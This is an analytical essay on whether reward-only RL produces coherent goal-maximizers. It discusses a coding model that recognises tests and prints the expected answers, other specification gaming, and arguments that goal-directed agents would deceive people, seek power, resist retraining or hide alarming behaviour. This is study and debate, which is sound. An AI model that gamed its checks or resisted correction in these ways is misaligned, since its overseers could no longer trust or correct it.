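# Whether agents trained on reward alone become coherent goal-maximizers

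## What is the dispute about?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. Most AI systems of 2026 go through some RL, but only after a long first phase in which they learn to imitate human text. Some researchers, and at least one well-funded company, want to drop that phase and have agents learn everything from reward.

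People disagree about what kind of agent training on reward alone would produce. Some expect an agent that pursues a consistent goal in every situation and therefore has reasons to gain power and resist anyone who interferes. Others expect a collection of habits and values, each tied to the kind of situation that shaped it, with no single goal behind them.

### A robot and a language model

Imagine a robot that has the job of clearing litter from a yard. A camera feeds a neural network, and the network sends commands to the motors. This network is the robot's policy, the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, and it depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The designers pick a reward: 1 for each piece of litter that falls into the bin, 0 at every other step. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the return, which is the reward added up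 over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Suppose the robot can either bin one can at the first step, or fetch three pieces from a heap and bin them together at the fifth. If γ is 0.9, the can gives a return of 1 and the heap gives 3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.97, so training favours the heap even though the first four steps earn nothing. If γ is 0.5, the heap gives only about 0.19, so training favours the can.

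To train the robot from scratch, the designers start with random weights and give it no demonstrations. At first the arm just jerks about. Eventually it knocks a can into the bin by chance, and the algorithm makes the commands that led to this slightly more likely. After many attempts, the robot learns to pick up litter. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of its makers, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that it began from "completely random behavior" and ended up much stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo.

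A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, a phase called pretraining. Its developers then reward it for answers that human raters prefer, or for code and mathematics that pass a check. By that time the model already writes in sentences and mostly does what a person in the same position might do. This starting tendency to act as humans do is called the imitation prior. Rewards modify this existing behaviour, whereas the litter robot's rewards had to build behaviour from random actions.

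Some agents are trained on both human data and reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

### What the robot might have learned

Suppose the robot now clears the yard reliably. The designers cannot tell from its score what goal it has, if any. A robot that prefers a clean yard to a dirty one would earn that score, but so would a robot with a few dozen learned reactions, such as reaching for shiny objects on concrete and opening its gripper above anything green and round.

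The usual short definitions of RL leave room for both views. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, Kahn (2026) writes that a model learns "to maximize a reward", then compares the process to operant conditioning in psychology, in which rewards strengthen the actions that lead to them. Maximizing suggests an agent with an aim, while conditioning suggests an animal with trained responses. Strictly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights towards maximizing reward. This leaves open whether the resulting policy also maximizes something, and if so, what.

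The dispute is about whether training on reward alone produces a coherent goal-maximizer or an agent made up of many contextual heuristics. A coherent goal-maximizer makes choices that serve one stable ranking of outcomes across many situations, and it pursues those outcomes by whatever means work. A contextual heuristic is a learned rule or drive that is active only in situations like those in which it earned reward. The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose an agent was rewarded for putting cans in a bin, and someone padlocks the bin. A maximizer looks for another bin or the key, while an agent made up of heuristics may well carry the can to the usual spot and drop it on the lid.

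These are the ends of a scale, and real agents will fall somewhere along it. A robot might work around every obstacle in the yard and do nothing sensible in the street. A heuristic that guides twenty steps in a row and adjusts to a moved bin already looks much like a goal. No physical agent can be a perfect maximizer. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed explain this with the "big world hypothesis" in the interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). They say the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so every agent must rely on severe approximations. The useful questions about an agent are therefore how wide a range of situations its consistency covers and how flexibly it chooses its means in them.

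### Three claims that can fail separately

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A litter-collecting robot cannot clear a yard if its battery is flat or someone has switched it off, and the same is true of a robot with almost any other job.

That thesis does not by itself show that agents trained on reward would seek power. The worry needs three claims.

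The consistency claim is that training an agent on reward, without imitation, gives it consistent goals. The claim is false if the trained agent is mostly a collection of heuristics, no matter how well it scores.

The scope claim is that these goals concern the world at large and the long term. An agent could be perfectly consistent without having such goals. A Go program might choose every move in order to win and have no preference about anything off the board, and the litter robot might care only about this yard, and only until its shift ends. If the discount factor gives almost no weight to rewards a week away, training does little to encourage concern for next year. The discount factor doesn't settle the question, though, because an agent's goal may have a different time horizon from the return that shaped it.

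The power claim is that agents with such goals seek power. An essay in Nautilus states, with little hedging, that under present methods, sufficiently intelligent agents would acquire instrumental goals to deceive and overpower people. But the drawbacks of gaining power may outweigh the benefits, or an agent may care about how it acts as well as the outcome, and refuse to disobey an instruction even when disobeying would serve its goal. There are theorems about when the best policy keeps an agent's options open, but their assumptions are also disputed.

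The worry depends on all three claims, so moderate doubts about each leave substantial doubt about the whole. Someone who gives the consistency claim 70 per cent, and each of the other two 70 per cent if the claims before it hold, ends up with about 34 per cent for all three. The remaining 66 per cent includes cases where agents could still be dangerous. A bundle of heuristics could include a drive to grab resources in some situations, and an agent with narrow goals can do a lot of damage within its domain.

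### Why the question has become practical

For some years the dispute was rather academic, because the strongest general systems all learned from human text. Silver and Sutton propose to change that. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that imitating humans limits how capable a model can become anyway. They also argue that human raters who judge proposals before anyone has tried them will mark down good ideas they don't understand. They want agents to produce their own data by acting, and to learn from the results.

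They acknowledge that RL lost ground earlier because its successes were limited to closed problems with precisely defined rewards. RL agents had matched or beaten people at backgammon, Go, StarCraft II and much else, but they never moved from simulation to the open-ended real world. Researchers turned to language models, which could handle a wider range of tasks.

Silver and Sutton now propose agents whose experience would run continuously for months or years, whereas a chatbot handles short conversations. The agents' rewards would be "grounded", meaning based on measurable events in the environment, such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. The agents would learn a world model, which predicts what their actions will lead to, and use it to plan. They would take steps that are useless or even harmful in the short term to achieve a later result. Much of the scope claim about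 goals is thus part of the intended design, since Silver and Sutton want agents that act on the real world over long periods. They give less support for the consistency claim. They describe what the agent should maximize and assume that a well-trained agent will maximize it. They also cite the hypothesis that pursuing a single reward well enough in a complex environment could produce general intelligence, but that hypothesis is about the agent's abilities and doesn't specify what it would use them for.

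Humans would still have a role in the training that Silver and Sutton propose. A user would state a broad wish, such as getting fitter, and a second neural network would turn it into a reward by combining signals like sleep, steps and resting heart rate. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct that network over time. Silver and Sutton call this optimization on two levels, with user feedback on top and the grounded signals below, and they expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of learning.

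Their safety argument relies on the same mechanism. They grant that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make the systems harder to interpret. But they argue that people can correct a bad reward function step by step. For example, a paperclip-making agent's reward would change once people showed concern, well before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

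The strength of this argument depends on the three claims. If an agent is a bundle of heuristics, or cares only about today's task, a new reward retrains its behaviour. But an agent with a consistent, long-term goal about paperclips has a reason to prevent the retraining, or to hide behaviour that would alarm people. So the argument is reassuring only if at least one of the claims is false, or if people correct the agent while it is still too weak to get around the correction.

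Silver left Google DeepMind at the start of 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. It has raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026). The British state has invested through its fund Sovereign AI (2026), and Google Cloud will supply the computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes Silver as saying he wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence". He has said little about his method. The clearest description is in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, where two of his investors, Huang and Lin, promise a system with no pretraining and no imitation, though investors have an incentive to make the idea sound pure.

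Silver told WIRED that the agents will learn inside simulations, where they will pursue goals and work with one another. He also presents this as a safety measure, because researchers will be able to watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones, before it acts in the real world. That would be useful, but it assumes that the agent will behave the same way outside the simulation. Silver and Sutton wrote in their paper that earlier RL agents failed to make the move from simulation to reality. They also wrote that the slowness of real-world experiments naturally limits the pace of AI progress, but this limit would not apply to learning in a simulator. Ravi Mhatre, one of the company's backers, thinks the approach may make alignment easier because it depends less on human behaviour. People who worry about losing the imitation prior think it may make alignment harder for the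 same reason.

Sutton and Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes its aim as intelligence from experience rather than from large data sets, but the founders are less strict about human data than this suggests. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he accepts any amount of pretraining and objects only to models whose weights stop changing once people use them. He says Oak's methods require learning "from scratch", by which he means training a new network with new algorithms. The data it learns from can include human culture.

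The technical plan is to give every weight its own learned rate of change, so that new learning does not erase old learning, and to keep adding random units to the network as it learns. The agent would also form its own abstractions, build a model of the world from them and plan with it. Sutton said that nobody in the field has yet shown an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it did this for board games and Atari video games. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

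Sutton regards having a goal as central to intelligence, and he named a "self-consistent" mind as his biggest ambition for Oak. He meant knowledge that stays in order while it keeps changing, not consistent goals. Safety hardly came up, but when an interviewer asked whether success would make humans irrelevant, Sutton said he did not think so at all and that the world would become more interesting for them.

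As of October 2026, neither company nor anyone else appears to have shown a general agent trained from scratch on reward. Researchers can study agents trained this way, but those agents play games or move around in simulated worlds.

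## What does imitation give an agent?

Developers who train a language model on reward often start with a model that already imitates people and add a penalty for drifting away from it. The penalty makes it possible to write down what imitation contributes, at least in an idealized case.

### Reward with an anchor

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the imitating model gives to an action a, which for a language model can be a whole answer. Let r(a) be the reward. Training looks for a new policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

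J(π) = E[r(a)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average reward under the new policy. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy more often takes actions that the old one rarely took. The developers choose β, which sets how much extra reward offsets a given divergence.

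At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. For that to hold, r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) must be the same for every action, which gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as a belief update, with the imitating model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The result is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. Without the penalty, Korbak and his co-authors show, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several if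 they tie.

Suppose a coding model can either write a proper program or use a loophole, such as recognizing the tests and printing the expected answers. The proper program has a prior probability of 0.999 and an average reward of 0.8, because some tests fail. The loophole has a prior probability of 0.001 and an average reward of 1.0. The odds of the loophole against the proper program are (0.001/0.999) × exp(0.2/β).

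| Prior of the loophole | β | Loophole's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 88% |

At β = 0.1 the extra reward multiplies the odds by about 7, and the loophole stays rare. At β = 0.02 it multiplies them by about 22,000, and the loophole takes over. The last row removes the human habit that made the loophole unusual, and 88 per cent of the responses now exploit it even under the stronger penalty. (Equal priors are only a crude stand-in for an agent trained from scratch, which would at first do neither thing.)

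Imitation therefore protects against the loophole by making it improbable, but the protection grows slowly as the loophole's prior shrinks. With a prior of 0.001, the loophole overtakes the proper program once β falls below about 0.029. A prior a thousand times smaller only halves that threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best possible policy, but training may stop far from it. A model has to produce a loophole by chance before the reward can strengthen it, so a loophole with a prior probability of one in a trillion may never come up. Training can also reduce variety more than the formula predicts. Under the formula, two correct answers with equal reward should keep their old ratio, yet *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that language models lose variety under this kind of training.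 *ARMOR* (2026) attributes part of this loss to the penalty itself, which penalizes a policy for outputs that were unlikely under the old model but does not directly penalize it for dropping outputs that were likely. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided that the old model already used them sometimes.

Some developers don't use the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but occasionally replaces the old model with a recent copy of the new one, so that learning doesn't stall. In the idealized case, each replacement multiplies in another factor of exp(reward/β), so five full rounds at β = 0.1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.02, with the loophole at 96 per cent.

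The penalty also does not reliably prevent specification gaming, which means earning a high reward through a solution the designers did not intend. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model earned reward by pleasing a second model that acted as judge. The researchers tried no penalty and penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed that the model had learned to exploit the first judge to a similar degree at every weight.

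A deeper difficulty is that the imitating model only approximates the people it learned from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a result about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such explanation is that the person acts normally until some new kind of event happens, and from then on does whatever maximizes reward. Until the event happens, this explanation predicts the same behaviour as the ordinary one, so no data count against it, and its weight is lower only by a factor that depends on the length of the extra program. When the event happens, an agent trained on reward can switch to a nearly reward-maximizing plan and incur only a small penalty, even if the real person would never do that. More data about people help very slowly,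 by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred.

Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and his co-authors also ran an experiment. They had an agent built on the language model Mixtral play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), instead of using a fixed β.

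With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. Almost all of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added very little. The agent with 10 nats did the same, but less completely. A third language model, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat one in 88.7 per cent of comparisons.

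A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to do reliably what the imitating model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would stay silent when a student speaks to them, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. They acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that the imitating model had failed to rule out, but the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximizes reward, and silence was simple for other reasons.

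Cohen is much less worried about imitation on its own. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very bad imitation of one, and training would constantly push against it. They also answer several arguments that a goal-directed part inside an imitator might take over. In one, the part that decides what the imitator should attend to learns to seize resources in order to predict better. They reply that in this part's experience, its choices have only affected the computation it belongs to, and the simplest model consistent with that experience contains no effects on the outside world. This reply is more speculative than their first argument. If both papers are right, imitating people is fairly safe, but maximizing a reward while staying close to an imitation of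 people is much less safe.

### How much of the competence comes from imitation?

The penalty matters less if reward training adds little. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that would learn as the brain does, thinks imitation supplies nearly all the competence of present language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says that when a current language model outputs a step of a skilful plan, 99 per cent of the explanation is that people would write that in similar circumstances. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" there. A person who watches someone skateboard, by contrast, copies them only if they want to, and may avoid skateboarding if they despise the skater.

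Byrnes backs the claim with figures that he admits are somewhat made up. A model might find a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ when its weights are random, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 per cent after training on automatically checked answers. Counting each doubling of the probability as one bit gives

pretraining: log₂(0.001/10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

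all reward training: log₂(0.3/0.001) ≈ 8 bits

Imitation gets about 95 per cent of the credit, which is close enough to 99 given that the numbers are invented. A later essay by Byrnes, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), credits imitation with 322 bits and RL with 10. The larger figure for imitation shows how much the estimate depends on the random starting point. A longer answer is less likely to appear by chance, so pretraining gets more bits for it, and many of those bits are for spelling and grammar.

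A reader of the 2026 essay objected that goals and dispositions may need very little information compared with all the facts in a model. For example, raising the share of the loophole described above from 0.1 to 96 per cent takes about 10 bits, which is as much as Byrnes allows for reward training. Even if his estimate is right about competence, reward training could still determine whether the model cheats. Byrnes largely agreed with the reader, but added that pretraining also supplies goal-like behaviour. A model that completes "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat can take similar actions once it has tools.

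Other evidence supports the claim about competence. Toby Ord estimates in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reward training offers on the order of a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining, because a long attempt may earn only a single pass or fail. The estimate compares the most a model could learn from each method, and it may learn less from both. Byrnes adds that models still reason in mostly readable English, although the reward usually doesn't require it, and that companies still buy examples for their models to imitate.

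In a direct test, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) conclude that models trained on checked answers stay within the limits of the models they started from. The original model can generally solve the problems that the trained model solves on the first try, if it gets enough attempts, up to a thousand or so. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several later findings of the same kind, in which reward training raises the success rate on a single try but lowers the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries, sometimes below the original model's.

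The main evidence on the other side is *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model on reward for much longer than usual. On some problems, the trained model succeeded every time and the original model never did, however often the researchers sampled it. Byrnes isn't convinced that this shows a new kind of solution. If a problem takes twenty correct steps and the original model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises each step to 95 per cent, the model succeeds about 36 per cent of the time, using only steps it already knew. This is a fair reply about where the steps came from, but it may not matter much for the question of goals, since an agent that reliably combines twenty familiar steps can pursue things that the original could not.

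Most of these tests used open models that are now old, as Byrnes notes. Developers also mix the two kinds of training, for example by having a model imitate its own successful attempts, so it is hard to tell how much each kind contributes.

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge tries to explain why reward training achieves so much when reward carries so little information. It can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. He argues that pretraining spends most of its information on predicting words that don't matter to the task, whereas every bit of reward is about success. But this works only when the model is already close to the behaviour that earns the reward, so reward could not teach a model language from nothing. An agent trained from scratch has to learn everything from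 the little information that reward provides. It also produces its own data, so bad behaviour leads to bad data and then to more bad behaviour. Millidge thinks this is why earlier game-playing agents needed so much practice, and why making their networks larger helped them less than it helped language models.

### Go, StarCraft and Diplomacy

For three games, researchers have built agents both with and without human data, and the results differ a good deal.

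The first AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The designers had also changed the network, so that match is weak evidence about the value of human data. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network as Zero, though it began from human games and relied on some hand-made features. After forty days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The paper also describes a network of Zero's design that learned only from human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught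 network was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero differed in style as well as strength. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players study, then came to prefer its own variations. It was slow to understand ladders, which are long forced captures that human beginners learn early. All these agents were rewarded only for winning, and they all searched ahead for winning moves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether human data had made AlphaGo pursue victory less consistently.

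In StarCraft II, a real-time war game, human data had a much larger effect, and in the opposite direction. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. During reward training, it was penalized for diverging from the imitating policy and received small extra rewards for following build orders from human games. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed these aids in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. The full version reached an Elo rating of about 1,540, and the version with no human data reached 149, a gap that implies the weaker agent would win about one game in 3,000 against the stronger one.

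The likely reason is exploration. A random Go player finishes its games and somebody wins, whereas a random StarCraft player almost never gathers resources, builds an army and attacks in a sensible order. The test had a fixed training budget, so it doesn't show that learning the game from scratch is impossible. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a comparably complicated game, from random weights. But its designers rewarded it for many kinds of intermediate progress, which put some human knowledge back in.

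The board game Diplomacy helps separate playing strength from knowledge of the conventions other players follow. Seven players move armies around a map of Europe, and nobody can get far without support from others. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) describes an agent called DORA that was trained without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games.

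Game theory explains the difference. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With seven players there can be many equilibria, and a strategy that works well in one group may fail in another, just as driving on the left works in Britain but not in France. An agent can learn which conventions humans use by imitating them, but not by playing against copies of itself.

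In a second paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent, Diplodocus, to stay close to human play. It uses the formula from the start of this section, weighting each set of orders by the probability that a human would give it, times the exponential of its expected value divided by a constant. Diplodocus uses a small constant for its own moves, so that it mostly plays to win, and allows for larger ones when predicting the other players, because it assumes they play more like humans. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and they came first and third in the Elo ratings.

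Diplodocus is also the one agent here for which the human anchor clearly changes what it prefers. When two sets of orders have the same expected score, it prefers the one a person would be more likely to give, and it will give up a little expected score to play that way. It therefore has a weak preference about how to play as well as a preference about who wins. DORA was trained without a human anchor. This does not show that DORA pursued winning more consistently, because the researchers measured how well it played, and better heuristics for the board could also explain its results.

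## Why expect a goal-maximizer once imitation is gone?

Byrnes credits imitation with nearly all the competence of present language models, and he expects far more dangerous behaviour from a capable agent that has never imitated anyone. He explains why in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence. If an AI founds a company and runs it well for years, or invents a new branch of science, it has chosen a long series of actions that would almost never come up by chance, so something must explain how it found them.

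Byrnes thinks only two things can explain impressive AI behavior in practice, imitation of skilled people and consequentialism. A consequentialist AI has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that will fulfil them. An agent trained from scratch on reward has nobody to imitate, so Byrnes concludes that if it does impressive things, consequentialism must be the reason.

Byrnes also thinks consequentialism leads to ruthlessness, because a search for whatever achieves a goal doesn't skip options just because they are unpleasant. If someone gives an AI the harmless-sounding goal of making a person happy, a strong enough search for the highest probability of happiness will find the option of drugging the person by force. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He is content for such algorithms to play chess or design chips, so his worry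 depends on the scope claim as well as on consistency.

Imitation gives language models some protection from becoming goal-maximizers. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that people who behave nicely in internet text mostly go on being nice when the situation changes, and that a model that copies them picks up the same tendency. Training on checked answers may wear this tendency away, since it favours whatever succeeds, and an agent trained from scratch would never have had it.

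Byrnes doubts that developers can keep the protection and still reach superintelligence. He imagines millions of language models sealed inside a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry without an outside teacher. To do the same, the models would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects errors to pile up. If they kept what worked, selection for results would slowly replace what they had learned from people.

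A commenter objected that a good enough imitator would also copy how people learn and invent, including the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying abstract mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to apply it to a new subject. His claim is about current models and could be false of better ones. The dispute matters less for agents trained from scratch, which don't learn by imitating people.

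### Other explanations of skill

The conclusion follows only if the list of two explanations is complete, and there are at least three other candidates.

The agent might rely on stored heuristics instead of planning. A spider builds a web with perhaps fifty thousand neurons and probably without much planning, because evolution already did the searching. RL training can likewise search through millions of attempts and produce a policy that just reacts. Byrnes could answer that nobody can let an agent found a million companies, and that the rules that worked for one may not suit the next. This is a good answer for tasks that are long, rare and new, but it is weaker if developers can simulate the task many times, as Silver hopes to do, or if the task breaks down into smaller ones that the agent has practised.

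Skill might also accumulate in a group without any member planning it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes evolution as a cycle of generating variants, selecting the ones that work better and building on them, and he says science progresses in the same way. Evolution produced eyes without having a goal. A population of agents could similarly make progress in mathematics by trying variations on old proofs and keeping those that pass a proof checker. Byrnes would call this selection consequentialist because it depends on results, but the checker does the selecting, and the agents themselves may have no desires about the future of mathematics.

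Finally, agents that train together might learn norms. Byrnes thinks an agent trained without special care would see people the way a person with no social instincts does. Such a person, on seeing a man in a queue, learns that standing there gets you ice cream, and joins only if they want some. Byrnes calls it a misconception that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95 per cent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. But we would expect this of an agent that cooperates out of habit and doesn't notice the difference. Byrnes assumes that the agent works out when cooperating benefits it, so he has already assumed a good deal of planning. Norms are only a partial alternative to his two explanations, however, because they explain why an agent behaves well but explain little about how it invents anything.

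Byrnes has a reasonable case that an agent with no human examples must do some goal-directed search to succeed at large, unfamiliar tasks. He hasn't shown that all the agent's behaviour comes from that search, or that the search always serves the same goal.

### A boat race

Byrnes also says that people who built RL agents in the 2010s will confirm that these algorithms are ruthless by default, when they work at all, and he points to cases of specification gaming. In one case, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players scored by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race.

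The case shows that training reinforced behavior that raised the score as the game defined it, and that the designers were wrong to assume a high score would mean a good race, but it doesn't show that the agent wanted points. A planner that knew how the game worked would circle, and so would a policy that had only learned to turn left after each target. If someone moved the targets to the far side of the course after training ended, a planner that understood the change would go after them, while the policy that had learned the turn might keep circling where they used to be.

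Sceptics also point out that training a language model too hard on a flawed reward tends to make it less capable. It may print "bean" over and over, which is harmless. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 2* that this happens because today's language models get their abilities from pretraining, and heavy reward training damages those abilities. The agents he has in mind would get their abilities from RL, so a flawed reward would produce a capable agent with a strange aim. His reply is sound if someone finds an RL method that can do this, but the boat example is not evidence that such a method exists, or of what goals it would produce.

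### Hard tasks and wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will make it want things. In the online resources for the book's third chapter, they define wanting by behaviour rather than feelings. An AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. Soares had used a similar definition in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, which he illustrated with an example from Yudkowsky. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, though nobody says this of an ordinary blender.

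Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares start with a thermostat, which keeps a house within a few degrees but will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at a low reading. A digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied is a step up. The wasp left a cricket at the entrance of her burrow while she checked inside. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, about forty times in all. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the check after two or three rounds. A beaver can probably go further and treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, fetching different twigs if the first ones break.

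Each step lets the animal cope with more obstacles, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the same holds for trained AI systems. They compare a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who knows the map. If a road is closed, only the second can plan another route. They argue that even a little planning helps, so training can strengthen it gradually, and that it should help more on harder tasks. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they accept that a simple drug discovery might cure Alzheimer's disease, but they doubt that any AI could cure ageing without choosing its own experiments and persisting when they fail.

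Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to Soares's version in the comments on Soares's post. He wrote that a system can be very good at answering "Which action would maximize X?" without wanting X, and may answer equally well when asked about Y. Soares had argued elsewhere that real projects are too unpredictable to plan completely in advance, so the planner has to stay involved. Another commenter replied that people could ask the question again whenever something changed. The people and the system together would then overcome obstacles in pursuit of X, but the people could change the goal by asking a different question.

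This objection works well for a language model, which takes its task from a prompt. It works less well for an agent trained from scratch on a single reward, because nobody asks such an agent a question, and any preferences that guide its planning come from training. Developers could train it on many different goals and state the current one as part of its input, which would bring it closer to Christiano's system. Silver and Sutton's idea of letting users set the reward might work this way if the agent learns to take on each new goal without being retrained.

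Another commenter on Soares's post brought up chess programs, which make excellent long plans but do nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board. If they count as wanting to win, then wanting doesn't imply much about behaviour in the real world. Soares can fairly reply that the real world contains many more obstacles than a chessboard, and an agent trained there has to learn to deal with them. But it would still learn to deal with the kinds of obstacles that came up in training, so a robot that can get round a locked gate has not necessarily learned to get round an owner who tries to stop it.

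*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could refute. This seems a little harsh on the argument about wanting, which implies that agents that do better on long tasks with many obstacles should also recover better from obstacles they have never met. Researchers can test that prediction. It is much harder to say what result would count against the further step from persistence during a task to a lasting goal that the agent would protect between tasks.

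Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that training produces a single goal either. They expect AIs to end up with many strange motives, much as people have separate desires for hot meals, sharp tools and popular friends. Each motive could persist without all of them fitting into one stable ranking. Showing that they do fit would take a further argument, such as the money pump argument, in which an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

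### Is search simpler than stored rules?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues try to explain when training would favour a mesa-optimizer, their term for a learned system that does its own optimization. The training algorithm can find good behaviour in advance and store it in the weights as heuristics, or it can build an agent that searches for good behaviour in each situation it meets.

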